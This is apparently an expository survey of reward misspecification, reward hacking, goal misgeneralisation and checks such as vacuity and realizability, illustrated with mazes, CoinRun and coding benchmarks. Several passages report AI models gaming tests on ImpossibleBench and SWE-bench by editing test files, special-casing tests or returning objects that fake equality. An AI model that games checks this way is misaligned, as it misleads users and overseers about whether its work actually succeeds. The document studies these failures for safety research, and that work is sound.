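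### How much value a single reward can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the fitted reward as belonging to a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's votes. They measure the loss to real users as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value the trained model delivers. In the example, choosing A over B gives a distortion of 0.94 / 0.6 ≈ 1.57.

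The analysis assumes that all values lie between 0 and 1 and that raters choose noisily, with a parameter β for how reliably they pick the option they value more. Without a limit on how far training can move the chatbot, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β². With one, it can grow exponentially in β. Some loss is unavoidable, because any method that uses one comparison per person has a worst-case distortion of at least about β/2.

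A method called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses raters would prefer at least half the time to those of any rival policy. It does this without giving responses scores. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy mixes the three responses.

These are worst-case results, so the method with the better guarantee can still do worse in a particular case. When the options are A, B and the paraphrase C, a majority prefers A to each of the others, so Nash learning selects A, which has an average value of 0.6. Ordinary RLHF follows the Borda count and selects B, which has an average value of 0.94.

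### Asking raters for more

With only one comparison per person, developers can't tell whether a population is indifferent between two responses or evenly and bitterly divided. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, under certain conditions two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of rater and how common each is. Developers could then choose to maximise the average, protect the worst-off group, or pursue another aim.

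In the mean-and-variance model, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore add two labels for each response, which record whether it exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

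One test used models trained on MultiPref, a dataset in which raters often disagree. Adding labels from another reward model or from AI judges raised accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second benchmark, an ordinary reward model scored 59.3%, and at least two of the three models trained with the added labels scored lower. Because these labels came from other models, they may also have reintroduced a single standard of quality.

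The choice of responses matters too, because people can't show a preference for a kind of response they aren't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) argues that chatbots' usual responses are so alike that comparing them reveals little about people's different preferences. Its dataset uses deliberately varied responses, and at least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts.

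### Using several rewards

Developers can fit several rewards instead of improving a single one. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a set of reward functions whose weights match the shares of raters who prefer each response. In the example, one function with a weight of 60% would score A higher, and another with a weight of 40% would score B higher. They prove that the number of functions needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of raters.

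They don't claim to recover the real groups, which can't be identified from anonymous votes. If raters split evenly on two unrelated questions, the same people may have voted together both times, or the two splits may be independent.

On four datasets, sets of two to four functions matched the votes better than any single function that always picks a winner. Such a function is a weak baseline, because when votes split 60–40 for A, always picking A gives a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict the 60% exactly. More importantly, developers can train a separate chatbot on each function, so that each chatbot has a consistent outlook.

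How much this helps depends on who gets which chatbot. If everyone in the example gets the response they prefer, the average value is 1, compared with 0.94 if everyone gets B. Picking a chatbot at random according to the weights preserves variety, but it lowers the average to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.94 ≈ 0.74, which is worse than giving everyone B.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that dividing raters into groups also leaves the problem of combining votes within each group. A separate reward for every person would avoid this, but current reward models are not good at judging what suits an individual. Leading models struggled in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tested them on pairs of responses that were equally good in general and differed only in how well they met a particular user's needs.

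*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines models that predict each rater's judgements separately. The models were better at predicting people who tended to agree with others, and more ratings from a person made no statistically significant difference to how well they predicted that person. People with unusual opinions have the most to gain from a reward of their own, but these models predict them least well, and asking them for more ratings may not help.

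## How these failures are classified

Nearly every classification of reward failures compares the reward a designer wrote with a "true" reward that captures what the designer wanted. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) points out that treating learning as optimisation assumes the developer has a function in mind to maximise, even though human preferences are vague and leave many unusual cases open. It still defines misspecification as a mismatch between the written objective and the intended one. That definition works when both objectives assign a value, but the intended one may not do so in a maze without cheese or on a question where raters disagree.

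### Definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is the general name for what happens when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor results by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two functions. In other words, the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, the owner of a house values three clean rooms equally. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

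The Pylint test fits this definition. Suppose the true reward is 1 for any working fix. A model that always writes a working fix but never uses the required function name has a true return of 1 and a test score of 0. A model that writes a working fix with the required name half the time, and nothing useful otherwise, has a true return and a test score of 0.5, so the tests rank it above the first model even though its true return is lower.

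Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may choose actions at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost any approximation of a reward function therefore counts as hackable, and they acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

The reward for cheese falls under the exception when the maze is empty. Every policy there is worth 0, so no change of policy can raise the reward at the expense of something else. Suppose, however, that the designer would object if the mouse chewed through a cable, so the true reward is −1 for chewing and 0 for anything else. The two functions are still unhackable, but other definitions give different verdicts:

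- *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the written reward to correlate with the true one. A constant doesn't correlate with anything, so the reward for cheese would not even qualify as a proxy.
- Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified if it fails to preserve the true ranking. The constant reward does fail, since it ranks chewing the cable level with leaving it alone.
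- *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), which studies whether monitors can spot hacking in a model's written reasoning, labels an output as hacking if its written reward is higher than its true reward. Since 0 is higher than −1, chewing the cable is hacking.

The last classification depends on where the designer sets the zero point for reward. If every run in the empty maze earned −1, chewing would no longer count as hacking, even though the policies would still tie. All four definitions also depend on the −1 for chewing, which a designer who never thought about cables won't have specified.

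### Kinds of faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards by how they depart from the true one. They illustrate the three types with traffic control:

- **Misweighting:** the reward covers the right aims but gives them the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for the acceleration that causes carbon emissions.
- **Ontological:** the reward uses a different measure for the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time.
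- **Scope:** the reward covers too small a domain, such as traffic on highways but not on local streets.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (2022) sorts faulty rewards into three types. Misweighting gives the right goals the wrong relative importance, an ontological error measures a goal by the wrong quantity, and a scope error measures a goal over too limited an area or period. The paper tested nine faulty rewards by training agents in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. More capable agents did worse by the true reward in five cases: one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. For example, when the reward was average speed, larger networks learned to stop some cars from merging onto a highway, which kept the other traffic fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck.

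Contradictory requirements are mostly misweighting errors, because the weights determine which requirement the agent sacrifices. A missing target is a scope error if the designer wants certain behavior in an empty maze but the reward doesn't cover it. Multiple targets can also be a scope error, as when the reward covers only one of two acceptable pieces of cheese.

All three types require a true reward, and whether a written reward counts as faulty can depend on whose true reward is used. In the glucose simulation, the written reward is low health risk, and the true reward is low expected cost for a patient with little money. Pan and colleagues use prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so avoiding one visit justifies at most about 4,200 extra units. A richer patient might want the lowest risk at any price, and for that patient the written reward would be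 the right one.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected behaviour, classifies reward hacking by whether the reward signal or the environment needs fixing. Agents in the game StarCraft II, for example, exploited a flawed reward signal. They were rewarded for damaging enemies, so they learned to let the enemies' shields grow back and then damage them again. Other failures happen because the environment has a bug or is missing a rule. After the developers patched the shield exploit, their agents found a way to break the simulator itself. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two categories "necessarily fuzzy" because the reward and the environment's rules define the task together.

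Both of these categories describe an agent that collects reward it doesn't deserve. Neither covers the mouse in the empty maze, which collects nothing, or a working Pylint fix that is denied reward because it lacks the right function name. The survey by Wang and colleagues has the same gap, because it sorts hacks by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator's blind spots, or the environment. Their explanation of why hacking occurs is more useful here. They argue that any practical score compresses a complicated aim, so very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can get the same score. The empty maze is the extreme case, because every behaviour there gets the same score.

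*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three defects in a specification: an omitted constraint, conflicting preferences, and "indifference between importantly different outcomes". Conflicting preferences can produce a contradictory specification. Indifference occurs in the empty maze, where the mouse may chew a cable and the reward is the same whether or not it does. Of the recent schemes, this one matches these failures most closely, although it has no entry for multiple targets.

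### Errors about what a person could have chosen

Systems that infer a reward from people's choices can also be wrong about which options those people had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

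The classification uses C_H for the person's real options, C_R for the options the robot assumes, and c\* for the best option in the two sets combined. Each class of error has a letter and a number. The letter is A if c\* was available to the person and B if it wasn't. The number is 1 if the robot's set is too small, 2 if it is too large, and 3 if the sets overlap but each contains something the other lacks.

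This scheme covers cases where the target is missing. Suppose a person guides a mouse through an empty maze to the exit, and a watching robot assumes there was cheese within reach. The robot will infer that the person prefers the exit to cheese. This error belongs to class B2 because the set of options the robot assumes is too large, and the best option in it was never available to the person.

The classification works less well when there are multiple targets, because c\* may not be unique. If two pieces of cheese are equally good and the person noticed only the left one, the error is A2 if we call the left piece c\* and B2 if we call the right piece c\*.

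Freedman and colleagues also simulated a person who took the word "goal" to mean "end" and therefore considered only routes that finished at the goal square. The best route avoided the lava and never reached that square, so the simulated person instead demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot inferred a badly wrong reward because it didn't share the person's assumption of a single target.

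### A wrong reward or a wrongly generalised goal

The most common division separates a faulty reward from a goal that the agent has generalised wrongly, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this division and gives the CoinRun agent as an example of goal misgeneralisation. But usage varies, and Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking.

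Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how an agent that behaves in an unintended way scores on the written reward. It scores highly when the reward is misspecified, but poorly in goal misgeneralization, because it is pursuing something else. This distinction doesn't cover the working Pylint fix, which scores poorly even though it does what the user wanted, or the yellow-line test, where every policy gets the same score.

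Shah and colleagues distinguish misspecification, where the feedback is incorrect, from goal misgeneralization, where the feedback is correct but underspecified. They also define three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want, the design objective is what they write down, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the system does. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. In the yellow-line test, the ideal objective may be blank, and the design objective gives everything a reward of 0. Only the revealed objective, going to the gem, is definite, so neither gap can be measured.

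The two groups' definitions of goal misgeneralization can also conflict. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If the designer wanted only yellow lines, that goal would be impossible in the test mazes, so going to the gem would not count as goal misgeneralization. It would count under Langosco and colleagues' definition, which has no such requirement.

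A failure that involves a missing target is not always hard to classify. Gopher was prompted to give the answer once all the values were known, but it responded to 6 + 2 with a request for the value of 6. There was no unknown to ask about, so the right response was clear, and the case is a straightforward example of goal misgeneralization. The schemes are hard to apply only when nobody has settled what the system should do without a target.

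Disagreement between raters also makes failures hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. If the training included few harmful questions, the model may have wrongly generalised a habit of giving informative answers. But the developers had told raters to prioritise helpfulness during training, so the raters may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of the developers guessed that some raters liked the harmful answers and others didn't. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

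The word "underspecified" can refer to either goal misspecification or goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat underspecification as the distinguishing feature of goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists it as a common cause of goal misspecification and attributes goal misgeneralization to limited training data. It adds that both failures can happen together.

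### Four cases compared

The table applies four of the schemes to cases from earlier sections. Langosco and colleagues classify the yellow-line test themselves, and the other entries are judgements about how each scheme would apply. The table omits choice set misspecification because none of these cases involves inferring a reward from a person's choices.

| Scheme | Yellow-line test | Erased number | Pylint test | Altered tests in ImpossibleBench |
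|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Scope error, if the designer wanted lines of any colour | Ontological error: having no single answer stands in for having no answer | Scope or ontological error | Ontological error: the tests stand in for the description |
| Dharna and colleagues | Neither kind | Flawed reward signal | Flawed reward signal, though a working fix exploits nothing | Both kinds |
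| Skalse and colleagues | Unhackable | Hackable | Hackable | Hackable |
| Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues | Wrong goal, if the designer wanted lines of any colour | Wrong reward or wrong goal, depending on the training | Wrong reward | Wrong reward |

The erased-number problem has two entries in the last row because two models failed on it in different ways. The model that answered 37 had practised on problems that were supposed to have one answer each. If the answer keys to those problems were right, the model wrongly generalised a habit of always giving a number. The model that replied "I don't know" did what its reward encouraged, but the problem has four answers, so the reward was wrong.

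Both of the categories in *AI Finds A Way* apply to the altered tests. The wrong expected result is a flaw in the reward signal, and letting the model edit the test file is a missing constraint. Which of them matters more depends on the model. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, in more than 79% of cases. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each more than 14% of the time:

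- editing the tests
- writing code that recognised a particular test
- returning an object that claimed to equal whatever the test compared it with
- keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the same input could produce different results.

Making the test files read-only prevents editing but not the other three methods. A developer who saw only the Claude results might think the environment was the whole problem.

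The yellow-line test is the hardest case to classify under these schemes. The reward was correct on every training level, so it seems unfair to call it misspecified because of a maze that contains nothing it was written for. Saying that the agent misgeneralized is no easier, since that depends on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues label this kind of case "observation ambiguity", meaning that several visible features identify the target in training but later no longer occur together. The label describes the training well, but it doesn't specify which feature the agent should have followed.

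### Whether these failures need a category of their own

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates specification failures from generalisation failures partly because their technical solutions tend to look very different. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems.

A missing target meets this standard. In the empty maze, the reward for cheese is 0 whatever weight the designer gives it, so measuring it more accurately doesn't help. The agent needs something else to do. GPT-5 cheated sharply less when it had the option to stop and flag a faulty task, which involved no change to any reward. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot that learns from people should return to a safe default policy if a person makes a choice that its model treated as impossible.

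One objection is that existing terms already cover these failures. We could call the empty maze a scope error, since the reward doesn't account for mazes without cheese, or an example of distribution shift, where a system faces situations that differ from those in its training. Both descriptions are true, but each suggests a remedy that might not work.

The obvious remedy for distribution shift is to train on the new situations. This worked in CoinRun, but it would not work in an empty maze or in the yellow-line test. The existing reward in both is 0 whatever the agent does, so someone must first decide what should earn a reward.

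Designers fix a scope error by extending the reward to the cases it omits. A city that monitors only its highways can do this because it already knows it wants less congestion on local streets. The designer of the yellow-line reward may have no such preference about gems and red lines. If the designer decides that lines of any colour should count, the failure can then be accurately described as a scope error, and no separate category is needed.

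A more serious objection is that missing, multiple and contradictory targets also require different remedies. A system with no target needs a way to decline. With several targets, the designer can accept all of them or let the system ask which one is meant. When requirements contradict each other, one must take priority, and changing the weights can sometimes achieve this. The argument that no reweighting can help therefore applies only to missing targets. If failures are classified by remedy, these fall into three categories, and some are ordinary faults in a reward. For instance, fixing the Pylint failure only requires a maintainer to correct the test.

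These objections make a single new category for all three failures hard to defend. Before classifying a failure, it is more useful to ask whether anyone had decided what should count as success in that situation. Someone had in the Pylint and ImpossibleBench cases, since the user wanted diagrams that included type hints and the instructions put the description above the tests. The erased-number problem has four correct answers regardless of what its designers thought. The existing schemes can handle these three cases, even if their labels differ. In the yellow-line test, nobody seems to have decided what should count as success, so there is no true reward for the schemes to use.

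The decision also has to be independent of the result. A designer who decides only after watching the agent run to the gem could call the same run a success or a failure.

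## Detecting the failure and asking which goal was meant

A designer can decide in advance what should count as success only if something reveals the gap before the agent runs. Engineers who verify hardware and software have two checks that can reveal such gaps in written requirements. A vacuity check detects rules that hold only because the situation they cover never arises, and a realizability check tests whether any system could meet the requirements.

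### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Suppose an office has a rule that its printer must eventually grant every request. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule is

G(request → F grant),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". A printer that nobody uses satisfies this rule, and so does one that has lost its network connection and can't receive requests. Engineers say that these printers satisfy the rule vacuously. This causes trouble in model checking, where a program examines every possible behaviour of a system to see whether a rule holds, because the engineer may see only that the rule passed. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, Beer and colleagues developed a method for detecting vacuous passes and for generating example runs in which the rule does some work.

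A common test replaces part of the rule with something impossible and checks the rule again. Replacing the grant this way turns the printer rule into G ¬request, which means that no request ever arrives. A system that satisfies this version never had to grant anything, so it passed the original rule vacuously.

*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out that a rule with no fault of its own can still be vacuous on a particular system. Reading the rule more carefully would not reveal the problem. The same is true of rewards, since the reward for cheese is trivial in one maze and not in another.

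For the mouse, the rule might be "if there is cheese, the mouse eventually reaches it". In the maze without cheese, every policy satisfies this rule, including one that chews through a cable. The check identifies this pass as vacuous because the rule would hold there even if reaching cheese were impossible.

The check can also reveal gaps in training. Suppose the cheese is always in the top-right corner during training, and the designer adds the rule "if the cheese is outside the corner, the mouse reaches it". Every training run satisfies this rule vacuously, so the designer would learn that training never tested it. However, a designer who hasn't considered that the cheese might move won't write the rule.

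Vacuity is not always a fault. A rule about what to do in a fire should hold vacuously on most days. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note that engineers don't consider every vacuous pass a problem, so they may wait a long time for a check whose results don't interest them.

Commercial model checkers now routinely look for vacuity. *Bounded Loops* (2026) observes that nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written checks used to decide whether an AI agent has finished a job. For example, a script that runs every test in a folder and looks for failures will report success if the folder is empty.

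### Whether a rule affected what the agent learned

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) applies vacuity checks to reinforcement learning. One example uses FrozenLake, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. An added rule requires the agent to visit a reset square at some point after stepping on an activation square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves and earn the same reward. One crosses the activation square and later the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. If visiting the reset square were impossible, only the second route would still satisfy the specification, because it never triggers the reset rule.

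Trained agents may behave differently from run to run, so Bacchiani defines a vacuity score:

V = 1 − P(the rule did some work | the run satisfied the whole specification).

If an agent satisfies the specification in 90% of runs and the reset rule contributes in 18% of all runs, then V = 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.8. The score is undefined if no run succeeds.

The environment may be the cause of a high score. Bacchiani therefore calculates the lowest score that any sufficiently successful policy could achieve. If an agent scores 0.8 and that minimum is also 0.8, the environment made the high score unavoidable. If the minimum is 0, the agent learned to avoid the situation that the rule covers.

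A designer might instead test a rule's influence by removing it, retraining the agent and comparing the results. Bacchiani proves that this test can mislead. Suppose one mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese without touching the wiring, and another for reaching it by any route. A policy that always reaches the cheese without touching the wiring is optimal under both rewards. The two trained mice may still behave differently, but only because training happened to break ties between optimal policies differently.

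The theorem covers rewards that depend only on whether the run satisfied the specification, and a penalty for each step could break the tie. The theorem doesn't show that rules never influence training. When Bacchiani compared two independent objectives instead of a stronger and a weaker version of the same one, the effect was detectable. All the training experiments used environments small enough to compute the best policy exactly.

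### Whether anything could meet the requirements

When the cheese is walled in, the rule about reaching cheese is not vacuous, because there is cheese, but every policy breaks it. Detecting this requires a different check, which is whether the specification is realizable, meaning that some system could satisfy it however the environment behaves. Several people arrived at this idea at around the same time, including Abadi, Lamport and Wolper in *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*.

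They treat the specification as a game between the system and its environment. The system wins if the specification allows the resulting behaviour, and the specification is realizable exactly when the system has a winning strategy. This is stricter than consistency, which requires only that some acceptable behaviour exists. One of their example specifications requires a register (a small store of data) to equal 1 eventually. This is consistent but unrealizable, because endless changes by the environment could keep the system from ever setting the register.

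*Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications* (Pnueli, 2006) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. It must never serve both at once and must keep responding to each. No arbiter can guarantee this, because a client might never give the resource back.

For simple goals, a computer can test realizability by working backwards. Suppose the mouse is in a corridor of four squares, with the cheese on square 4 and a door between squares 3 and 4. After each move by the mouse, a caretaker may open or shut the door.

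1. Mark square 4 as winning.
2. Mark any position from which the mouse can move to a winning position, whatever the caretaker does next. This adds square 3 with the door open on the mouse's turn.
3. Repeat until nothing changes. Square 2 never qualifies, because the caretaker can shut the door as soon as the mouse reaches square 3.

The mouse starts on square 1, which is not marked, so the specification is unrealizable. It is still consistent, since the mouse gets the cheese if the caretaker leaves the door open. If the caretaker had to leave the door open eventually, the mouse could always succeed by waiting on square 3.

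The environment also chooses the starting state, so the layout of the maze is effectively its first move. "Reach the cheese" is therefore unrealizable if the environment may choose a maze with no cheese. To pass the check, the designer must state explicitly that every maze contains cheese the mouse can reach, which is part of the single-target assumption.

Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) describe an algorithm that finds such assumptions. Given an unrealizable specification φ, it computes an assumption ψ about the environment that is as weak as possible while making "if ψ, then φ" realizable. For the mouse, the repaired specification might be "if there is cheese within reach, reach it". But in the empty maze, the mouse satisfies this specification whatever it does, so the designer still needs another rule for that case, such as requiring the mouse to report that there is no cheese.

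Other researchers train agents to do as well as possible when a specification can't be met. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021) looks for a policy that has some chance of completing the task and, if none exists, for the one that fulfils as much of it as possible. Cai, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Minimally-Violating Continuous Control for Infeasible Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, split an infeasible task into shorter subtasks of reaching some places and avoiding others. These methods give an agent something useful to do, but if the cheese is in a forbidden corner, the measure of violation determines whether the mouse skips the cheese or enters the corner, much as the weights in a reward function do.

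Realizability checks can require a lot of computation. Pnueli recounts that the discovery of a doubly exponential worst case, where running time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, discouraged research for a long time. The check also treats the environment as an opponent, so it rejects a task even if only extraordinarily bad luck would make it fail.

### Checks on the reward itself

A designer who has written a reward function but no logical rules can compare the best and worst returns available in a maze. This requires solving two planning problems, one to maximise the reward and one to minimise it. If the two returns are equal, the reward is trivial in that maze. With a discount factor of 0.9 and cheese three steps away, the best and worst returns are 0.81 and 0. In the empty maze both are 0, so the reward is trivial there.

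This check fails if the reward includes a small step penalty. With the earlier step penalty and exit, the returns in the empty maze range from −0.1 to −0.019. The reward is no longer trivial, but it still doesn't specify what the designer would want the mouse to do there.

The table compares the three checks. The rule for the vacuity check is "if there is cheese, the mouse reaches it". The last column uses a reward without a step penalty.

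| Maze | Vacuity | Realizability | Best and worst returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheese | Detects the problem | Detects the problem | Detects the problem |
| Cheese walled in | No verdict, because the rule fails | Detects the problem | Detects the problem |
| Cheese in a forbidden corner | Misses the problem | Detects the problem | Detects it if the reward is all-or-nothing, but not with partial credit |
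| Two pieces of cheese | Misses the problem | Misses the problem | Misses the problem |
| Cheese always in the corner during training | Misses it without a rule about cheese elsewhere | Misses the problem | Misses the problem |

All three checks miss the second piece of cheese because an extra way to succeed makes the requirements easier to meet. In a maze, a program could count the pieces and warn the designer if there isn't exactly one. Counting the ways to succeed is harder in tasks like fixing a bug, where nobody can list every program that would work.

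Language models can also review a reward before training. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents turn a description of a robot's task into a complete training problem. They work in a fixed order, from the objective to the constraints and finally the reward. Another agent can review each stage against a checklist. For the task's parameters, the checklist covers units, missing limits and possible contradictions.

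The system improved the rate at which the researchers obtained working robot policies. However, the reviewing agent steps in only when the agent responsible for a stage gives its own work a low confidence score. If that agent assumes every room contains the object to fetch and is confident in its work, the work would not be reviewed.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If a specification passes these checks but fits several goals, the agent can keep considering all of them instead of committing to one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they have in mind, so the reward is much better evidence of what they want in that environment than in others.

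In the main example, a designer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths and avoiding grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain no lava, then sends the robot somewhere that has some. Let r̃ be the reward she wrote and r a candidate for the one she intended. The model is

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(β × V(r̃, r)),

where V(r̃, r) is the amount of r that the robot would earn on the training maps by following r̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate r. A candidate that favours grass becomes less likely, because Alice would probably not have written a reward that avoids it. But candidates that differ only in how they value lava give the same V on maps without lava. The written reward therefore leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

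The exact calculation is difficult because it requires comparing Alice's reward with every other reward she might have written and working out how the robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One compares her reward with a sample of alternatives. The other treats the robot's behaviour on the training maps as if Alice had demonstrated it, and applies inverse reinforcement learning.

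The robot must then act despite not knowing the value of lava. Suppose the target is worth 10 and each step costs 1. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour takes eight steps. Three values for lava are equally likely:

| Route | Lava worth −20 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
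| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across candidate reward functions crosses the lava, just as it would if it had no uncertainty about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot maximise the worst-case reward across a sample of candidates, so it takes the detour.

In the experiments, lava made up 5% of the test maps, and robots using this method entered it less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method still worked when the robot had no specific indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and Alice's reward depended on those labels. The robot then had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that would explain behaviour planned from the labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that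 sum.

Worst-case planning also requires a reference point, because adding a different constant to each candidate reward can change which plan has the best worst case. If the researchers give the starting state a reward of 0 under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. They got better results by giving the average behaviour from training a reward of 0, probably because a route like the training routes was usually still available. In an empty maze no such route exists, so staying put may be the better default.

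Unlike the reward for cheese, this approach can give the mouse a reason not to chew cables. If the candidates include penalties for chewing them, the training mazes won't have ruled those penalties out, because a mouse heading for cheese has no reason to chew a cable. A cautious mouse will therefore leave the cables alone in a maze without cheese, but it will also avoid unfamiliar things that the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

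In the yellow-line test, the cautious agent's behavior depends on whether the run ends at the first object. Suppose the candidate goals are "reach something yellow" and "reach a line". If the run ends at the first object, both the gem and the red line are worth 0 in the worst case, so with a small penalty for moving, the agent would stay where it is. If the run continues and the penalty is small enough, the agent can visit both objects and satisfy both candidates.

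### Learning two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

Inverse reward design needs a list of candidate rewards, and in a video game the designer might not know what to put on it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had an algorithm generate the candidates in *CoinRun*. They trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then placed the coin at random in 50,000 test levels.

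The algorithm, called ACE, also explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two hypotheses: that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end, or that it was for getting the coin.

The researchers compared four agents:

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the simple policy |
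|---|---|---|
| Simple policy that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| "Prudent" agent that maximises the average of both hypotheses | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent told which hypothesis is correct | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The simple policy matters because an agent running to the right will often touch the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the standard agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid obstacles. The standard agent also ignored a visible coin behind it while jumping against the right-hand wall, but the last agent in the table turned back for the coin in the same situation.

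That agent needed one bit of human feedback. The algorithm can show an overseer two images, each scoring highly under a different hypothesis, and the overseer picks the one that shows success. The agent then trains on the chosen hypothesis for another 100,000 steps. Even with the right goal, it still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels.

With 50,000 test levels, random variation between levels changes these percentages by only about 0.2 points. Variation between training runs could be much larger, as the yellow-line experiments showed, and the paper gives only one score for each agent. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

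The experiment was favourable to the method because some of the images that ACE explored showed the coin away from the end of the level. If the coin had been at the end in all of them, ACE would have had no evidence to distinguish between the hypotheses. The designer doesn't have to name the competing goals in advance, but someone still has to collect examples in which they differ.

### Asking about particular states

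Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that designers may write rewards based on false beliefs, and they use questions to recover what the designer expected. Their algorithm handles two kinds of expectation: that the agent will visit a certain state, and that it will never visit a certain state. It requires the designer's beliefs about the environment as input and assumes that the designer expects an optimal policy.

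The algorithm first works out which policies would be optimal in the environment the designer has in mind. If one of them visits a state, the designer can't have meant to forbid that state. If one of them doesn't visit a state, the designer can't have meant to require it. This leaves two lists:

- **Possibly forbidden:** states that no optimal policy visits.
- **Possibly required:** states that every optimal policy visits.

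The agent then looks for a policy in the real environment that visits every state on the second list and none on the first. It does this with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. For each listed state, a variable measures how far the policy breaks the expectation about that state. If all these variables are 0, the agent can go ahead without asking. Otherwise, it asks about a state that causes a conflict.

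Suppose the designer thinks the mouse can reach the cheese through the left-hand passage, but that passage is blocked and the real route is through the right-hand one. The left-hand passage is on the "possibly required" list and the right-hand one is on the "possibly forbidden" list. The mouse may ask whether it must visit the left-hand passage and whether it must avoid the right-hand one. If the designer answers no to both, the mouse removes both passages from the lists and fetches the cheese. If the designer answers yes to either question, the mouse treats that expectation as a firm constraint.

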